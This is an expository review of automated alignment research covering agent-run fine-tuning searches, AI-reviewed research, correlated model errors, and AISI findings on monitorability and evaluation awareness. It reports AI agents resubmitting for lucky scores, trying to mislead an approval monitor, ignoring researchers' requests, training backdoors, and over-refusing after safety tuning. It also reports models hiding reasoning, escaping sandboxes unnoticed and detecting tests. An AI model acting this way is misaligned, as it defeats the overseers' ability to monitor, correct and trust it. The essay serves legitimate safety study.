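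The best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception were very similar. Both treat Gemma's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, then train it to give the same answers under pressure, for instance when a user offers a tip for an answer they prefer. The human researcher proposed concentrating on prompts where Gemma had changed its answer under pressure. The agent added pairs of passages that were identical except for one statement, such as whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. Gemma had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't learn the task by contradicting whatever it read. The human proposal guarded against the same problem by including cases where the pressure favoured the true answer.

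Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began with one of the human proposals scored about the same as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, they also gave five agents a different human idea each. Those agents explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and their final scores were no higher than those of agents without a human idea.

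This seems to conflict with the April study, in which Wen and colleagues got better results by giving each agent a different vague hint. The difference may be that in August the agents began with a survey of published solutions to well-studied problems, and the human researchers drew on much the same papers, so the researchers' proposals may have added little. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues caution that the experiment tests only whether it helps to have a person choose where the agents start, not whether human ideas help at all.

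### What the agents tried

Most of the agents' methods refined published techniques. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less likely. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Across all ten failures, about three-quarters of the methods used text that the target model had generated.

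To find out which ingredients mattered, the researchers repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could change.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a finished text, while self-distillation trains it to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to every possible next word. For example, the copy can see only the question, while the model in training also sees the user's mistaken opinion and has to respond as if it hadn't. The winning method from the unrestricted search also adjusted the copy's activations to make it less sycophantic. At least for this failure, the agents gained much more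 from changing how the model learned than from changing its data. The researchers ran each restricted search only once, so the small difference between the two kinds of data isn't meaningful.

Two extra runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, required the agents to be original. An agent could train a method only if a Claude judge found it surprising enough. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, however, the novel method was much safer than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

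In other reruns on sycophancy, the researchers removed parts of the agents' working environment. Agents that couldn't read one another's findings reached 17.1% instead of 23.3%. Among agents without internet access, those with a literature survey reached 29.4% and those without one reached 20.7%. But scores from identical runs vary by more than these differences, so the comparisons are only suggestive.

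### Larger models and an unfinished Claude

Repairing one failure can make another worse, but the main experiment scored only one failure at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second kind of search that used Petri to rate ten kinds of behaviour together. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, each agent with eight GPUs. These behaviours overlapped only partly with the original ten and included self-harm and child safety.

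With ten behaviours, a plain geometric mean would too often be zero, so the researchers changed the formula. If a method improves $k$ of the ten behaviours and recovers shares $c_1, \dots, c_k$ of their gaps, its score is

$$\frac{k}{10} \times (c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_k)^{1/k}.$$

A method scores 0.20 whether it recovers 20% on all ten behaviours or 40% on five and 0% on the other five.

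The best acceptable methods scored 0.22 on GLM and 0.39 on Qwen. The behaviours were fairly easy to improve together, but improving them conflicted with helpfulness. The agents found a way to get GLM to 0.48, but the researchers' check rejected the resulting model because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions of GLM, 69 had this fault. Safety scores like these mean little unless somebody also measures how often the model refuses reasonable requests.

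Chen and colleagues then tried a similar search on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved before training was complete. This time the researcher was Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model that scores 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 158 for Opus. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. Developers may later want to use a trusted model to align a stronger successor, and this test is a small-scale version of that.

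In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which has been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72% of it. Sonnet's solution used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Two published training recipes for open models used far more data, with roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for Tülu 3 (about 125 times as many) and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat (about 580 times as many). Anthropic originally described Sonnet's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, but Chen and colleagues do not make this claim in the current paper.

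Even the smaller ratios somewhat overstate Sonnet's performance. The checkpoint had already received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data, so Sonnet was improving a partly aligned model. Production training must also address many problems beyond the ten in the audit. The 65% comes from the audit that Sonnet was trying to do well on, so a new kind of test might show a wider gap between its version and the released one. Still, the result suggests that a weaker model can quickly do much of the measurable alignment work on a model about as capable as itself.

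### Cheating

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). After each run, a Claude model read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious one in full.

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Some cases belong to more than one category. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

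The true rate may be higher, since the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The final reviewer was also the same model as the agents it reviewed.

The most common violation, submitting the same method repeatedly, is hard to distinguish from ordinary hill-climbing. An agent is allowed to submit ten slightly different methods, but this gives it as many chances at a lucky score as submitting one method ten times. The monitor can't remove this kind of luck, so the audits and held-out benchmarks matter more here than the leaderboard.

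### Failures without a benchmark

The agents can repair only failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, and others because they were too rare or minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. The agents also depended on a good deal of human preparation. For each candidate benchmark, the researchers first read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the model was showing the failure rather than misunderstanding the question.

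In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research. He points out that designing the benchmark is often the hardest part of an empirical project, and that AI could take over the rest of the project without taking over this part. Chen and colleagues' study fits this description well. Choosing a poor measure would be a serious mistake, and repeating the search might not expose it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) reports that metrics used for hill-climbing often fail to capture the intent of an alignment task, and that independent reruns converge on the same strategies and failures.

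The capability check is similarly limited because it uses only three tests, so a method could have damaged a model's coding or its command of other languages without anyone noticing. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs last. Developers often put a model through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo the effect of 30 minutes of safety training.

The short training runs also helped the agents try so many methods. Chen and colleagues warn that feedback may become much slower for failures that appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. The loop isn't specific to alignment, so somebody could instead use it to improve a model's score on a benchmark of general ability.

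## Why errors in automated alignment research are hard to catch

The agents in the August study repaired failures that people already knew how to measure. A developer about to release a new model has to judge whether the model is safe overall, and no benchmark settles that. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents doing honest work could lead a developer to a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. A misaligned agent might also sabotage the research, but their argument doesn't rely on this.

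### How honest work could produce false confidence

In one hypothetical scenario, a developer builds a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of the current agent work with human researchers to align the next one and collect evidence for an overall safety assessment. If the estimated risk of scheming is low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. A mistake at one stage can carry over to the next, since the new agent may start work with undetected faults.

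From there the argument has four steps.

1. The developer needs an assessment that is calibrated as well as favourable. If assessments put the risk at 1% in each of many cases, the model should turn out to be scheming in about 1% of them.
2. Producing the assessment involves fuzzy tasks that people judge with systematic errors, so some faulty research will pass review.
3. Agents' errors are likely to be harder to spot than those of human researchers.
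4. Later experience may not correct the errors in time, because it might consist of a deployed model causing serious harm.

If all this is right, agents have to be good at these tasks before anyone relies on the results. Rewarding them for work that people approve of won't achieve this, because people approve of some faulty work.

The second step is hard to dispute. Somebody has to judge how far the results of an honesty test on a small model apply to a large one, how several findings add up, and whether the research has missed an important danger. Scientists have often got such judgements wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists were able to correct this mistake because they could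 keep testing the idea. Psychologists have had more trouble correcting theirs because their hypotheses are harder to test.

The fourth step applies to some errors much more than others. If a fix for sycophancy doesn't work, users will notice and the developer can try again. Bowkis and colleagues observe that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument is strongest for a model that is more capable than any deployed before and could do irreversible harm, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be a disaster.

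### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment research also contains undetected errors, so the third step is a comparative claim that the problem is worse when AI does the research. Bowkis et al. give five reasons to expect this.

Optimisation pressure is one reason these errors are hard to catch. Suppose reviewers nearly always notice a miscalculated average but seldom notice an unrepresentative test set. An agent trained on their approval will learn to calculate averages correctly but will have little incentive to choose better test sets. Its papers will contain fewer errors, but reviewers will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Something similar happened when Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, and the plans filled with superfluous detail that the grader scored as rigour.

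Agents may also make alien mistakes, ones that a person would be unlikely to make and a reviewer therefore doesn't look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can read the name. This is easy to fix once someone notices it, but subtler leaks are harder to find because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people miss.

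The third reason is that copies of one model share their weights and training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated. The fourth is that agents can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and leaves more room for hidden connections between findings. Finally, a method for aligning a system much smarter than people might rely on concepts that no human reviewer can understand.

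These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured whether AI-written alignment research contains more errors than human-written research when both have passed human review. The paper's examples of AI error are mostly crude. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The paper acknowledges that a reviewer can catch such errors fairly easily, but warns about the errors that will replace them as agents take on work that is harder to check.

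AI can also help with the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers. This is worrying for safety research, because an unstated assumption is also an omission. The test did not include optimisation pressure, since nobody had trained an author to write errors that these reviewers would miss. Litvak also did not measure how often the systems objected to things that were correct.

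Reviewers are much better at catching errors when they can see how the research was done. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up without help. They invented a problem that the systems couldn't have seen before, which was to work out the hidden rule behind strings of coloured shapes. Both systems sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or made up their own, without saying so in their papers. Both also chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is.

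Luo and colleagues had a language model try to tell flawed projects from sound ones. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports 53.7% and 81.5% for a later version of the study. So logs are worth reading, but a team of agents can produce more of them in a day than a person can read in a month.

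### Ten studies with one assumption in common

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues do not quantify this effect.

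Suppose a developer starts with even odds that its model is safe. Each study comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. All ten come out favourable. If the studies are independent, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to

$$\frac{0.4^{10}}{0.4^{10} + 0.8^{10}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{10}} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that there is a 20% chance that this is false. If it is false, each study comes out favourable with probability 0.8 whether the model is safe or not. A safe model still produces ten favourable results with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. For an unsafe model, the probability is now

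$$0.8 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.0216.$$

The probability that the model is unsafe is therefore

$$\frac{0.0216}{0.0216 + 0.107} \approx 0.17.$$

The same ten results leave a risk of 17% instead of 0.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, and more studies that rely on the same assumption can't reduce it.

| Favourable studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
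|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 17% |

Testing the assumption itself would help much more. If an experiment cut the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, the original ten studies would leave a risk of about 5%. But researchers can only test an assumption they have noticed, and the studies' results may give little hint of this one. In this example, if the model is unsafe, the correlation between any two studies' results is only about 0.1.

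A LessWrong commenter replying to Bowkis and colleagues compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated using data from a period when house prices only rose. Their models fitted that period well but failed together when prices fell. More data from the same period would have made the analysts more confident without correcting their error.

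Another reader doubted that developers would make this mistake with AI research, because people who know that much of it is poor, but can't tell which parts, will give all of it less weight. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds about as much as a few thousand human ones, so the main harm would be wasted work rather than false confidence. Careful people will probably behave this way, but giving all the research less weight doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. A developer who counted the ten studies as only five would put the risk at 3%, still far below 17%. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to reduce the weight only slightly.

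### How correlated models' errors are

AI systems seem to make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. If the models had been just as accurate individually but made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

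Kohli estimates that the nine models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The estimates for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8, so people's errors are correlated too, but less so. These questions are much simpler than research, and some of the answers counted as model errors may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, as well as among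 models from the same developer.

Litvak's results are more encouraging, because combining the reviewers raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. They are compatible with the less encouraging results, because a vote among nine models goes wrong if six share a misconception, but a single reviewer can catch an error the others miss, provided that somebody takes the objection seriously. Developers can therefore catch more errors by asking a mixed group of AI reviewers for objections than by having them vote.

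### Three automated runs at Arcadia Impact

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes what these problems look like in practice. Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gave teams of four to six Claude agents a task and told them how their work would be scored. The agents submitted findings, saw their scores on a shared leaderboard and could read one another's work. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

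The researchers found it hard to tell from the submissions how a run had gone. The most useful tool they found was a "check-in". They copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and its behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. An agent can answer these questions falsely, and asking about competition may suggest the answer. The submissions are better evidence, but reviewers have to know which parts to check.

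**Teaching a model invented concepts.** In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of attributes, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones when it saw only some of them. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public score and was optimising directly against the held-out one, which was supposed to provide an independent check. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in the hope of a lucky result. This was also the most common form of cheating in the August study. None of this spoiled the run, but the researcher had missed it. The team suspects that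 people who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

In the second run, the agents had to train a backdoor into a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The backdoor had to survive further fine-tuning without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once because the researchers had accidentally made the test too easy. The agents then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. The researchers call this by far their most successful run. When they repeated it, the agents again built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

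As the run went on, the agents described their work in increasingly private jargon. One submission's title began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The researchers still had to check the result, and the jargon made that harder because the work was difficult to understand.

They think the run went well because the agents no longer had a score to optimize and could work toward the purpose of the task instead. Bowkis and colleagues would find this less reassuring, since they warn that a flaw in a measure designed by agents will spread to all the research that relies on it. The two views are easier to reconcile for a task like this one, where people can check whether the backdoor still works after fine-tuning. People could not check a new measure of honesty so directly.

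In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models graded the post. The agents noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

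The researchers tried to stop the resubmitting in three ways. They told the agents to try something new, but the agents changed some wording and then went back to resubmitting. They changed the scoring, but the agents worked out the new system, confirmed that it was noisy too, and carried on. Finally, they supplied a draft that a human researcher had written independently, which the agents submitted once and dropped after it got a mediocre score. The agents followed their original instructions to maximise the score over the later requests.

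On the third task, the researchers instead underestimated the work. When they repeated it with a different Claude model and no interventions, the researcher dismissed the run as worthless. The check-ins then revealed some real work, including by an agent that had restarted with a fresh memory and begun to collect data from the Alignment Forum. That agent went back to focusing on its score after losing first place.

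The two versions of this run are also a small example of correlated research. Without anyone suggesting it, agents in both looked at Inspect, a program for testing AI models, and calculated what share of its code changes Claude had written. Both used the figure as their main evidence. Someone who read the two posts separately might have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

Three runs at one organisation can't show how often such problems occur. The third task was also unusual because it specified which conclusion the agents should reach. The researchers suspect this may have encouraged the cheating by implying that misrepresentation was acceptable.

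### Two incomplete remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. The first is generalisation: training an agent on related tasks with known answers and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, if the real task is to design an experiment that shows whether a model is being honest, researchers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might have to learn what makes models honest to predict well.

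The drawback is that the agent also learns the tests' flaws. If a test scores confident answers as honest, an agent can predict its results perfectly by learning to recognise confidence. To find out whether the training had worked, somebody would have to judge the experiments the agent designs, which people couldn't do in the first place.

Researchers can get some indirect evidence by training on the easiest problems and testing on slightly harder ones that they can still check. If the skill carries over to the harder problems, it may also carry over to problems that nobody can check. The April study gives a reason to be cautious about this extrapolation. One of its methods did well on small models but produced no measurable gain on a production model, and the researchers found this out only because they could still score the result.

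The second remedy is scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. One method breaks a hard question into easier ones, has people answer those, and combines the answers. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question until they narrow the dispute to a single point a person can check.

When a fuzzy question is broken into smaller ones, the smaller ones may be fuzzy too. For example, an assessment of a model might depend on how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Breaking up the question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

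The other difficulty is combining the answers. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from the last, so a single false step is enough to refute the conclusion. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings. In the example of the ten studies, a judge could check each one and correctly find nothing wrong, yet the conclusion would still be far too confident. A method for combining the findings would need to track which ones depend on the same assumptions, and existing methods don't do this well enough.

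Part of the problem may be easier than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. In a reply to them, an engineer who tests robots and other physical systems pointed out that his field has ways to measure how many of the relevant situations a set of tests covers, and to search for kinds of situation that nobody thought to include. Using these methods would turn one large judgement about a model's behaviour into many smaller checks. He acknowledges that they wouldn't help with correlated evidence or show whether a test measures alignment at all.

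Researchers can test both remedies on problems that only experts can judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. If they succeed, the same techniques might help alignment researchers with work beyond their own ability. He doubts that any technique would let a crowd of untrained people evaluate new string theory, however many small questions they divided it into.

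### Human research as the alternative

Human research has a poor record of reliability, so reviewers' failure to catch errors is not enough reason to reject AI research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, human peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into papers. Training the reviewers helped little. In a study published in 2018, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 articles from *Science* but could reproduce only 26% of them. Readers can't check a result that nobody can reproduce, though it may still be correct.

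Litvak's best system caught 71% of the planted errors. AI systems already look useful as an extra check on people's work, though this result doesn't prove that they are better reviewers than people, because the human trials used different papers and errors. Using AI to check AI is less promising when the author and the reviewer tend to miss the same errors.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make the same kinds of error, so past human errors don't refute their argument. Those errors do mean that a developer can't make a safety assessment trustworthy simply by leaving AI out of it. Human researchers also share assumptions, and there are too few of them to test everything that matters.

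### Carlsmith's case for trying anyway

Carlsmith lists many ways for automated alignment research to fail and still thinks developers should try extremely hard to make it work. His goal is Leike's minimal viable product, an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Developers might build such a system and still fail, because research at that level isn't enough or because they give it too little time, computing power or staff.

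Developers might also have models capable of alignment research but be unable to get them to do it. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Making a model good at a particular job takes a lot of tedious effort, which developers may not put in. Or people may misjudge the research because the model plays to their biases, cheats, or produces work they don't know how to evaluate.

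He is less worried about this last problem than Bowkis and his co-authors are, partly because people can use evidence beyond the research itself to judge it. Someone assessing a string theory textbook can try to follow the arguments, but can also check who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Similarly, researchers can study how a model behaves across many situations and what happens inside it to decide how far to trust its work on questions they can't check. He also expects people to put a lot of effort into the problem, because other industries need AI to do work that is hard to judge too.

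Carlsmith's main reason for trying to automate alignment research is that the alternatives look no better. He thinks it would be unwise to count on alignment being easy, powerful AI arriving much later than expected, governments agreeing to a long global pause, or scientists using AI to develop working computer copies of human brains that could do the research. A system as good as the best human researchers should also be easier to align than a superintelligence, so anybody who could align a superintelligence unaided could align such a system. A failed attempt could still produce evidence of danger that persuades developers to slow down. He considers slowing down extremely important even if the attempt succeeds, because doing a great deal of automated research in a hurry would be very dangerous.

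Carlsmith's optimism depends on how much of the work people can test. He counts research as conceptual only if nobody can test it before having to rely on it. By this definition, Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research, because physicists could check its predictions. He thinks the kinds of experiments researchers already do could take developers most of the way to an automated alignment researcher, which could then run many more experiments on how to judge conceptual work.

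Carlsmith and Bowkis's team agree that using the combined experiments to judge safety is at least partly conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first such system without much help from AI. Bowkis's team thinks it is one of the tasks people are most likely to get wrong, and that more good experiments would not make it easier.

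## How much alignment research needs to learn from capable systems

Carlsmith hopes that experiments can take developers most of the way to an automated alignment researcher. Whether they can depends partly on which models the experiments use. Small models are cheap, widely available and too weak to do much harm, but they may not behave like the systems people worry about. The strongest models are a better guide to those systems, but researchers can't study them until someone builds them.

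### The case for working near the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explains why it builds powerful AI despite worrying about it, and gives four reasons why safety research needs large models. The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as debate, only work on large models. Researchers have to see how methods and problems change as models grow, because they ultimately care about future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that researchers will need large models to produce convincing evidence of this.

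*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, tested simple ways of making a model more helpful, honest and harmless, such as giving it a suitable prompt, and found that the benefits increased with the model's size. Learning from ranked answers also often improved more with size than imitating good answers did. A team with only small models would have underrated these methods.

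In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that this need creates a difficult trade-off. Safety research on large models might speed up the development of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

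In *Anthropic*, a page of his published notes, Andy Matuschak finds the argument unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. The founders, funders and employees of a company like Anthropic have strong reasons to go faster, so a claim that they will hold back needs a long justification. He also asks why other companies would take any notice of Anthropic's safety research. Even if he is right, the research could still need large models, but his objection is a reason to doubt that a company selling them can judge impartially how many it needs for safety research.

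### The case for waiting

According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", and that progress on capabilities had helped make systems safer.

One commenter on the transcript, who had done early work on training models with human feedback, replied that the relevant question is how safe a system is when it reaches a given level of capability. Making weak systems smarter sooner doesn't remove a danger, because weak systems were never going to kill anybody, even though smarter ones may understand better that people don't want them to cause harm.

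The commenter did not object to safety work that incidentally makes models more useful, but was much more doubtful about scaling up faster to study safety problems sooner. Deliberately building a stronger model adds more capability than improving one by accident. Most research that needs the stronger model can also wait until it arrives. Meanwhile, researchers can do work that suits current models, design experiments that detect problems faster, and prepare for the next generation. The commenter suspected that people overvalue being the first to pick up easy results, but called the question complicated and far from settled.

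Building a more capable model early for alignment research, rather than waiting for it, helps only to the extent that the work doesn't also bring dangerous models forward. Suppose a model capable enough for some important experiment would normally arrive in two years, and a dangerous one in four. If a company builds the first model a year early and the dangerous one still arrives on schedule, researchers have three years to study the first instead of two. But if the company's work also brings the dangerous model forward by a year, they still have two years to study the first, and they have lost a year of preparation.

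The commenter thought Anthropic's handling of its first model was a reasonable example, because the company had used it for research for a long time with almost no publicity. A company that depends on selling its latest model would find this harder to do.

### The case that neither is enough

A more pessimistic view is that no experiment on a weaker model can settle how a superhuman one will behave, even if the weaker model is the most capable available. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. In its most pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable, yet everything might look fine until very powerful systems exist. For example, a model might behave well only because it isn't yet capable enough to gain by behaving badly, and in tests it could look just like an aligned model.

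Bowkis and colleagues point out that more capable models can also misbehave in more ways. One example is gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately behaves in ways that influence how training changes it. A weak model may not do this only because it can't, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger model would behave.

The step-by-step plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine should work fairly well if behaviour changes gradually. It works much less well if a model suddenly becomes able to misbehave without being caught, because the last harmless model might then look almost the same as the first harmful one. Experiments on harmless models can't rule this out, but they could show that a danger has already appeared, and developers can act on that.

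### Subjects, assistants and early warning

People who say that alignment research needs capable models may want to study the models, get help from them, or find out whether they are dangerous. These needs call for different kinds of access.

A researcher whose subject is the model itself needs a model that shows the behaviour she is studying. If she is studying lying under pressure and a 2-billion-parameter model already does it, she can start with that model. If no existing model shows the behaviour, she may have a reason to want a stronger one sooner, though the problem of timing still applies.

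An AI research assistant has to be capable, but the model it works on can be small. In the April study and most of the August experiments, large Claude models worked on much smaller open ones. The assistant can even be slightly weaker than the model it studies, as Claude Sonnet 5 was when it worked on Opus 4.8. An alignment team can use any general model on the market, and if it wants to fine-tune the model, expert feedback may be harder to get than capability. A better assistant would presumably do better research, but it would also help capabilities researchers.

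For early warning, people need access to the model that a developer is about to release, since its predecessor may lack the dangerous ability. They don't have to build the model themselves; the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests other organisations' models before release. Developers still have an advantage, because they can control a model's training and examine its internal activity as much as they like. But early warning can't be the reason for building a model, because the warning is needed only because somebody is building it.

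### Which findings depend on scale

Many alignment failures occur in small models, including all ten that Chen and colleagues studied. Their fixes also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, but one of the April study's methods failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Small models therefore seem a sensible place to look for fixes to common failures, as long as someone tests those fixes on the model people will use.

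Monitoring is a clearer case of a safety method that depends on scale. Developers often have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning so that the first can stop the second before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

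One of these properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. A researcher who tested a monitor only on older models would have overestimated how much information the monitor could get from newer models' reasoning.

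AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off.

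The trend isn't perfectly smooth. The newest model AISI tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32%, lower than Mythos 5.2 but higher than the earlier models. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

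These findings are good evidence for Anthropic's claim that researchers have to test safety methods on strong models. They are weaker evidence for building such models sooner, because AISI took its measurements on models that companies were going to release anyway.

### When a model suspects a test

Capable models are also increasingly likely to detect that they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

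The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered in about 29% of transcripts that it was being tested. The two figures come from different tests, so their difference is only a rough sign of a trend.

Anthropic's own audits allow a better comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous cheema (2026), collects the figures from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge decided whether the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a particular choice. The judge found such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

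Chinese models show this behaviour too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that they had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If other developers' models acquire the behaviour this quickly, researchers may not have to wait long to study it outside the frontier models.

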